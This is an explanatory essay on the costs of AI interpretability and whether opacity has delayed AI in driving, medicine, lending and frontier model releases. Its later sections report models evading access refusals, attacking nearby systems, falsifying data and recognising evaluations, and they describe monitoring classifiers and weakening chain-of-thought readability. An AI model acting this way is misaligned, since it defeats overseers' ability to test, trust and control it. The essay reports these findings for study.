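The extra layer contains about 4% of the model's weights. If it also added 4% to the computation, it would delay a company whose computing power grows fourfold a year by only about ten days. That estimate leaves out the labelling and any loss in the model's performance caused by the layer.

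To find out, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer and fitted scaling laws to both. It reports that the layer causes a "small, fixed" offset, but the offset is in the laws' exponents, so it isn't a fixed percentage of extra computation. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with the layer improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. Guide Labs thinks this is probably an artefact of the smallest models. In a model with 10 million weights in its main network, the concept layer accounts for about 89% of all the weights, which makes small models look bad and the trend steep.

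Comparisons with other companies' models also don't show whether the concept layer makes Steerling less capable. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven tests, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Steerling beat Llama 2 by 3.4 points only because it scored 44.4 on a test of grade-school mathematics, where Llama 2 scored 13.1. Llama 2 averaged about a point higher on the other six tests. Guide Labs had added a lot of mathematics to the last stage of Steerling's training, so the lead may have nothing to do with the concept layer. The fairest test would be to train a second 8-billion-weight model on the same data without the layer.

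The clearest sign of a tradeoff between understandability and performance is that Guide Labs kept the remainder. Removing it would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance suffered too much when Guide Labs tried this. In the finished model, concepts account for about 88% of the contributions to the scores, including the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. The layer also explains only the last step of the calculation. An engineer can see that "Risk and Danger" made a word more likely, but not how the rest of the network calculated that the concept applied.

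A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. A test by Guide Labs partly answers this by showing that the concepts affect the output. Before the last stage of training, strengthening a concept inside the model raised its average presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07, on a scale from 0 to 2, but made the writing worse. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and produced better writing. A concept may also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem that Guide Labs calls leakage and tries to limit during training.

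### Reasoning that people can read

Written reasoning at first made AI systems both more capable and easier to understand. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Developers found that models solve harder problems if they write down intermediate steps and then use them as input, much as a person does long division on paper. People can also read these steps, which are called a *chain of thought*.

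Training a model to make its reasoning easy to check can make it less accurate. One method is a game in which a model writes solutions to mathematics problems and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether they are right. The first model sometimes has to write a convincing wrong solution, so the verifier learns to spot errors, and the first model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier can confirm. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024, the first model's accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. They called the difference a "legibility tax".

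Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an even larger tax in a small model. They then split the job in two, training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier could check:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only to get the right answer | 57.0% |
| To be both right and easy to check | 22.3% |
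| To be right, with a second model rewriting the solution | 56.9% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the company has to run a second model for every answer. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. A rewritten solution is also an explanation after the fact, which may be good enough for mathematics, where a valid argument is useful whoever thought of it. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why a model deleted a file, because the translator may produce a sensible reason that played no part in the decision.

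Developers could also get more readable reasoning by using smaller models, but this can cost more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. A weaker model has to write down more of its reasoning. Suppose a model with 20 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 3,000. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its weights times the tokens it writes, so the smaller model costs 1.5 times as much, and the user waits longer.

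### Cheaper reasoning in numbers

Models write slowly because they have to finish each token before starting the next. Some researchers therefore train models to reason in lists of internal numbers, each of which can hold more information than a word. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that wrote about 2,840 tokens of reasoning for each case. Its developers replaced these with 10 internal tokens and report comparable recommendations. Keeping the readable reasoning would be expensive for a company that makes recommendations all day.

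Researchers disagree about how much harder such a change makes models to understand. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that internal reasoning works well only if another program can decode it, which would mean that efficiency and interpretability go together. But decoding sensible reasoning from a model is weak evidence that the model used it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier researchers had taken for internal reasoning also appeared in comparable models without a mechanism for such reasoning, and even in untrained models.

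The issue arose for frontier models in September 2026, when The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique *recurrent depth*. In general, a model using recurrent depth passes internal numbers through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

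Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Greenblatt and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed a warning about this a year earlier. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those who signed the warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They asked developers to measure how well people and other models can monitor a model's written reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If reasoning became less readable during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever the later training had gained.

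The authors signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. However, researchers have done some of the measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions for a language model to score reasoning on two points: whether a person can follow it, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored well at the time. A developer can run the same test before and after a design change that increases speed to see how much readability was lost.

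More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. If so, developers who want to keep reasoning readable will have to give up more of the improvements that their competitors use, even if no developer sets out to abandon readable reasoning.

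### Who pays, and who gets the money back

If only one developer adopts a more interpretable design, it pays for the extra computation while its competitors can spend the same money on better performance. Most companies could absorb a cost of 4%, but none could compete at the frontier with a design that needed 100 times as much computation. An agreement among all the leading developers would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, but each would still have to trust the others to keep to it.

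The people who benefit from an interpretable model are often not the ones who pay for it. Rudin points out that a company can charge for COMPAS because it is secret, but could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. If a mistake on the form keeps someone in prison for too long, the company doesn't suffer the consequences. She also acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computation and expert time to build. She proposes, among other things, that anyone selling an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate an interpretable one would be, so that buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, they gain from the opaque model.

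A developer may recover some of the cost by fixing problems faster. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing a harmful answer to the concepts and training documents behind it, then suppressing those concepts while the model runs. If this works reliably, it could replace a round of retraining.

Suppose an interpretable design for the invented 106-day project doubles the time for each change from five days to ten, which adds 20 days over four rounds. If it also cuts each diagnosis from six days to two, the team gets 16 of those days back. The design then saves time overall only if approval takes less than 26 days instead of 30. A hospital or bank that has to explain its decisions might well approve an interpretable model that much faster, but someone choosing a chatbot probably wouldn't ask whether it's interpretable.

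The cost of making a model interpretable includes the cost of running it after release. An interpretable model that is less efficient costs more every time someone uses it, but it saves the team diagnosis time only when something goes wrong. An interpretable design is therefore easiest to afford for a system that makes few but important decisions, such as who gets bail, and hardest for one that answers billions of questions a day.

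## Has opacity delayed AI in driving, medicine and lending?

An error by an AI system can kill a patient or a pedestrian, or lead a lender to wrongly deny a family a mortgage. People therefore have good reason to ask for explanations in medicine, driving and lending. AI has spread more slowly in all three than its developers predicted, but opacity delayed it only if people would have adopted an equally accurate system sooner had they understood it. A system that drives badly, or that no hospital can afford, would have been delayed even if people had understood it.

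### Two ways to build a self-driving car

A *modular* design has separate parts for finding the objects around the car, predicting where they will move, and planning a path. If the car fails to stop for a cyclist, engineers can check whether it missed the cyclist or detected the cyclist but planned badly. An *end-to-end* design is a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, so it doesn't have to produce a list of objects that engineers can check.

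Tesla has tried both modular and end-to-end systems. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer the modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". But Tesla found it very hard to write human values into code. For instance, a driver may cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle, and it is hard to write a rule for how deep the puddle and how empty the lane must be. Tesla therefore replaced the old program with an end-to-end network, accepting that problems would take longer to diagnose.

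Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, criticises that choice. Waymo (2026) argued in August that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions, and that nobody can build trust with a black box. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

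Waymo, which competes with Tesla, uses a driving system that is only partly modular. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that Waymo trains the system's parts together, end to end, and that they pass each other learned numbers with no obvious meaning. The system also produces readable outputs, such as objects and the layout of the road, which other software can check. A separate safety system in the car monitors every path the main system proposes. These features make the car easier to check, but the safety system also uses AI, so the car's behavior is still not fully explained.

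### What the two services have shown

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Hubbard, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), counts a record 1.53 million rides in California in September. The growth followed a poor summer, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

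By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The company publishes how many fewer crashes it had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |

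Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used federal crash reports that other researchers can download. The human figures come mostly from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrected for this only in the last row, so the first two rows probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. But Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

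Tesla has much less evidence. In July 2026 it reported "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). At the human rate in Waymo's data, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about 1.4 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about a quarter of the time. So even if "notable" covered every injury, Tesla's record was too short to show that its cars were safer than human drivers.

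The total had grown to nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026) in the Chinese news report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Tesla had also begun carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the number of Cybercab crashes in the first two months at eight. Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver.

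A critical newsletter by Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that Tesla's crashes have risen faster than its mileage. Outsiders have trouble settling such arguments because parts of the federal records are secret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe redactions in the records of three deaths involving Tesla's driver assistance, a separate product that requires an attentive human driver. Publishing the full records would help people judge how well Tesla's network drives, though it would not explain how the network works.

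### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car was no worse. This is the same calculation as the 3/n rule for tests without a failure:

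miles needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries no more common than with human drivers, if none occur | 3.9 million | About 2 months |
| Deaths no more common than with human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
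| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | About 400 years |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the second target, but that target applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts because the human rate also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. A fair test would also need a human death rate for the same kinds of road, since RAND used a national average.

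The barrier that Kalra and Paddock described has become much easier to overcome. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone from July to September 2026. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles there in about two years. But Waymo can drive that much only because it already has permission to carry passengers, and regulators granted that permission without waiting for the company to reach RAND's figure. In August 2023, when California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, the company had driven less than a thirtieth of the 275 million miles.

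Test distances are long because deaths are rare. They would be just as long if engineers could read every line of a car's program, so opacity is not a direct cause. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies needed other kinds of evidence as well as test driving, and opacity rules out one of them, the line-by-line tracing that aviation uses. Delay also means more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in wide use would drive more, learn faster and become safer sooner.

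The history of Google and Tesla gives little reason to blame opacity for their missed deadlines. Google's project took 11 years to become a driverless service open to the public, in Phoenix in 2020. In 2019, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted more than a million robotaxis by the following year. Tesla still used the design that was easier to debug, but its cars could not drive well enough. It launched a driverless service only after it switched to the more opaque design, though computers and training data also improved over those years.

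Some of Tesla's current delays come from regulatory questions that any car without a steering wheel would face, whatever software drove it. On the day the Cybercab service began, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Another federal inquiry could show how opacity delays repairs. A member of the public has asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, and the petition included links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). If the complaint is right, Tesla's engineers may have to collect more examples of school zones, retrain the network and see whether the speeding stops. If a modular car had the same fault, its engineers could check whether it had misread the sign or had read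 it correctly and failed to slow down.

### Cruise: a fault with a fix and a company without a permit

The most serious stoppage in the driverless car industry involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

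Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the software was designed to pull the car over out of traffic. In early November, about five weeks after the accident, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a similar collision. Five weeks is fairly quick for a serious fault in a complicated machine, and the diagnosis was possible because the car logged what it had detected and its decisions.

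California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had never told the officials about the dragging. They had relied on the video to show it, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive them.

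Cruise stopped all its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024, the company admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the service the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The evidence suggests that Cruise's incomplete disclosure delayed it more than the opacity of its AI did. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning and had a repair by November, but the company never carried the public in driverless cars again. California might still have suspended the permits if Cruise had told it everything, since the accident was a real safety failure. It is much less likely that an honest company with a working repair would have stayed off the road for a year.

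### The pneumonia network that doctors never used

Medicine has a clearer case of opacity keeping an accurate system out of use. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and also safer, since hospitals expose people to other infections.

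*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models for ranking patients by risk. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted list of factors, scored 0.77. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

The project was also testing a less accurate system that wrote its predictions as readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about this. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous that patients with it probably went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the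 treatment worked.

Suppose that about 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that intensive care reduces the death rate among those with asthma from the 20% expected at home to 5%. The records show only the 5%, so a model trained on them learns that asthmatics have a below-average risk of death. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends home the asthmatics, and 20% of them die.

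Testing the network on held-back records would not have revealed this mistake. The asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care, so the mistake would have helped the network score well. A trial on real patients could have revealed the mistake, but only by harming some of them.

The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining the network. They rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, the network might send them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

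This delay meets the test at the start of the section. The network was the most accurate model available, the researchers did not give money or liability as their reasons for rejecting it, and they would probably have taken it to a trial if they could have understood it. They were right to worry, because the danger was real and ordinary testing could not find it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data 20 years later with a model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few terms for pairs of factors:

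risk score = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, breathing rate) + …

A doctor can see from the readable model's curve for age how much each year adds to the risk. On data covering 14,199 patients and 46 factors, this model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The readable model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could correct this by deleting or redrawing one curve.

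Reading the model revealed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got care earlier. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning that it was either normal or not measured. Noticing such problems and deciding what to do about them takes medical knowledge, so a readable model saves time in diagnosing them only if people with that knowledge read it.

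The decision also depends on the use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care people actually receive. The same opaque model could be dangerous in a hospital, which needs to know what would happen if it changed that care.

Today's engineers could easily find the asthma problem in the old network by running each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without. They could quickly do the same for all 46 factors, and even for all 1,035 pairs of factors. They couldn't run this test on a chest X-ray, because it has no list of named factors to switch on and off.

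### Medical devices that reach patients without an explanation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by mid-2025. About three quarters were for radiology, where networks are hardest to explain. The FDA does not require developers to show how a network reaches its answer. It authorised most of these devices after the company showed that its product was about as safe and effective as one already on sale.

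A developer can also enter the market with a good trial. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 patients at ordinary clinics. It detected the disease in 87% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. The company also accepted liability for the system's diagnoses, which removed one reason for a clinic to hesitate.

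Opacity still makes a legal difference for some software. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors can avoid FDA regulation if it lets them independently review the basis for its advice. A company selling an opaque program that predicts risk from patients' records may therefore have to go through a review that a company selling a readable one can skip. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images.

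Hospitals may not use a device even after regulators authorise it. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for medical AI. Only two uses, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. Claims omit devices that hospitals use without billing separately, but the finding suggests that payment is a large obstacle. Doctors' distrust of opaque systems is probably not the main problem, since hundreds of radiology devices have found buyers and investors.

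### The sepsis model: fast adoption, slow discovery

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

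Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases at the alert level the researchers studied. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one who had it. On the scale used in the pneumonia study, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. Epic disputed the study's method, but in 2022 it changed the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

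The model was a form of logistic regression, the same readable type that the pneumonia project had chosen for safety. Like COMPAS, it was opaque because its owner kept the details secret. Hospitals could still have tested it on their own records before switching on the alerts.

Opacity did not slow adoption here, and it may have helped a weak product spread. The model came with records software that hospitals already had, so they could install it easily, while checking it took extra work. Requiring evidence would have slowed deployment, but it would also have spared doctors and nurses years of poor warnings.

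### Do lenders have to explain their models?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that for some uses, people's inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker". His example was mortgages, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. This is the strongest claim that opacity delays AI in lending, but it is only partly right.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses an application to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific. "You failed to reach our minimum score" is not enough, but "your debts are too high compared with your income" may be. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

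A lender can therefore comply if it knows which inputs mattered, without knowing how the model works inside. Suppose a model predicts these chances that an applicant will fail to repay:

| | Normal debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 5% | 10% |
| Low income | 8% | 17% |

An applicant with a low income and high debts has a predicted risk of 17%, compared with 5% for someone with neither problem. If the lender starts at 5% and changes income first, income adds 3 points and debts add 9. If it changes debts first, debts add 5 and income adds 7. On average, income adds 5 points and debts add 7, so the lender lists debts as the main reason. These averages are called *Shapley values*, and many lenders use something similar.

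The method explains a decision after the fact, and it has weaknesses. The answer depends on which applicant the lender treats as normal. A model with thousands of inputs also has far too many orders to try, so software has to estimate the averages. In 2022, the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial tools for explaining lending models. Some did well at finding the inputs behind a refusal, but the tools varied in quality and none was best at everything.

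In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law for many lenders, warned that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving accurate reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025. But the requirement to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on that guidance. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 mainly concern discrimination.

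Banks also have to manage *model risk*, the risk of losing money or breaking the law because a model is wrong or misused. In 2011, regulators issued guidance telling banks to document each model, have independent staff challenge its assumptions, and keep comparing its predictions with what happened. In April 2026, the regulators replaced it with more flexible guidance that excludes generative AI. This may remove some paperwork, but a bank wanting to use a language model for an important decision now has less official advice on what would satisfy an examiner.

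Lenders were using machine learning under these rules long before 2025. Upstart, an online lending company founded in 2012, makes more than 90% of its loans without a person reviewing the application. Most are personal loans, but it also offers credit secured on homes. In 2019, the bureau published results supplied by Upstart, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with interest rates 16% lower on average.

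Upstart also faced a real delay. In 2017, the bureau told the company in a letter that it did not intend to take action over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in return Upstart shared information about the model. In 2022, Upstart wanted to add many new variables, which the bureau would have needed time to review, so the company asked to end the arrangement and avoid the wait. The model's complexity had lengthened the review, but the law allowed Upstart to make the changes without a review.

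American mortgage lending changes slowly for reasons other than opacity. Lenders sell many mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, so they have to follow those companies' rules. The companies' regulator approved two newer credit scores in October 2022 but didn't announce that lenders could use one of them until July 2025. The whole industry had to update its software and risk estimates, which it would have had to do even for a score that anyone could calculate by hand.

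Amodei's claim is more convincing for a language model that reads an entire application and makes the lending decision. Switching single words on and off would produce a poor list of reasons for a decision that may draw on bank statements, letters and an employment history. The model might also infer an applicant's ethnicity from a name or an address. Lenders can avoid much of this by using the language model to extract income and debts from the documents, and leaving the decision to a model whose reasons they can calculate. The law therefore affects which tasks lenders use opaque AI for more than whether they use it.

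### Banks that look inside language models

Some banks are trying to meet the demand for explanations more directly. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) examined how attention works in GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, when it is asked to identify possible violations of fair lending law. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two analysts at the British bank Barclays, applied similar methods to trading, the tone of financial news, bias and hallucinations. They believed their paper was the first of its kind in finance, though Golgoon and colleagues had published theirs ten months earlier. Tatsat and Shater acknowledged that banks did not yet use the methods widely.

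The Barclays work has since moved towards monitoring. A version published in the trade magazine Risk.net in September, Tatsat and Shater (2026), *Beyond the black box*, is about detecting and locating changes in how a model computes its answers. A month later, Tatsat and Shater discussed it as a way to monitor AI in an interview with Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

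This could help a bank's model risk staff decide whether an updated model needs a full new review. If they could show that an update had changed only the part that handles, say, the tone of news reports, they might check only that part. But the bank needs access to the model's internals, which it has with an open model and usually lacks with one it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has yet shown that such monitoring leads a bank to approve a model sooner.

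### Consumers who don't ask

The public has adopted opaque AI faster than almost any earlier technology. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by October 2025 about 800 million people were using it every week. OpenAI could not explain why ChatGPT gave a particular answer, but this does not seem to have deterred many people.

Knowing less about AI may even make people keener to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who scored lower on questions about how AI works were more willing to use it. They did not think AI was more capable or ethical, and they were more afraid of its effects. But they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link between low scores and willingness weakened or reversed for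 tasks that people don't associate with such qualities, such as analysing test results.

The researchers mostly measured what people already knew instead of teaching some of them and comparing the groups, so the results don't prove that a course on neural networks would make anyone use ChatGPT less. The results also concern ignorance of AI in general, not the opacity that even experts face.

Consumers can be less demanding than a hospital or a bank. Someone who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot can ask for another, and is usually the one affected by the mistake. A doctor who sends a patient home, or a lender who refuses a mortgage, is deciding for someone else and may have to defend the decision in court. The difference shrinks when people ask chatbots whether to see a doctor or how to invest their savings, because no regulator or risk department checks the answer before they act on it.

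## Has poor understanding delayed the release of frontier models?

The company that builds a chatbot does most of the checking itself, before release. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly delayed *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It published many of the dates and reasons, so we can examine how far poor understanding caused the delays.

### From a trained model to a release

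OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

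GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through several kinds of test, starting with its capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra then scored 100% on an existing test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on well-protected software. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

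OpenAI also ran alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Some of these could block the model even from use by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked nearby systems when its assigned hacking task was extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
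| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

Outside evaluators had much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its written reasoning on two of those days. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

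OpenAI has since arranged for Apollo and three other organisations to work in a secure environment on its premises, which may give them longer to investigate.

Astra came out 27 days after the announcement of 7 August. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. The two periods are not quite equivalent, because the 27 days began with a warning about Astra's abilities, not with the end of its training. Still, more elaborate testing has not made the last stage before release longer than it was for GPT-4.

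### What looking inside the models contributed

OpenAI's published case for Astra's alignment relies mainly on the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, and uses the model's internals for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check the internal activity of a model at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. Such a classifier can flag suspicious activity without explaining its cause.

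The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. If a company monitored all its computing this way, and its computing power grew fourfold a year, the monitoring would set it back about seven weeks. The real delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its computing.

Anthropic has given interpretability a more prominent place in its assessments. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its first to include tests based on detailed study of a model's internals. Anthropic released that model even though it behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on the model's internals, according to the summary *Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*.

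These findings changed how much people could trust the behavioural tests, and with Claude Opus 4.6 they helped engineers find faulty training data. But no leading company appears to have said publicly that it cancelled a release because of something it found inside a model. Every OpenAI delay with a published reason began because of a model's behaviour or capabilities.

### The Hugging Face incident

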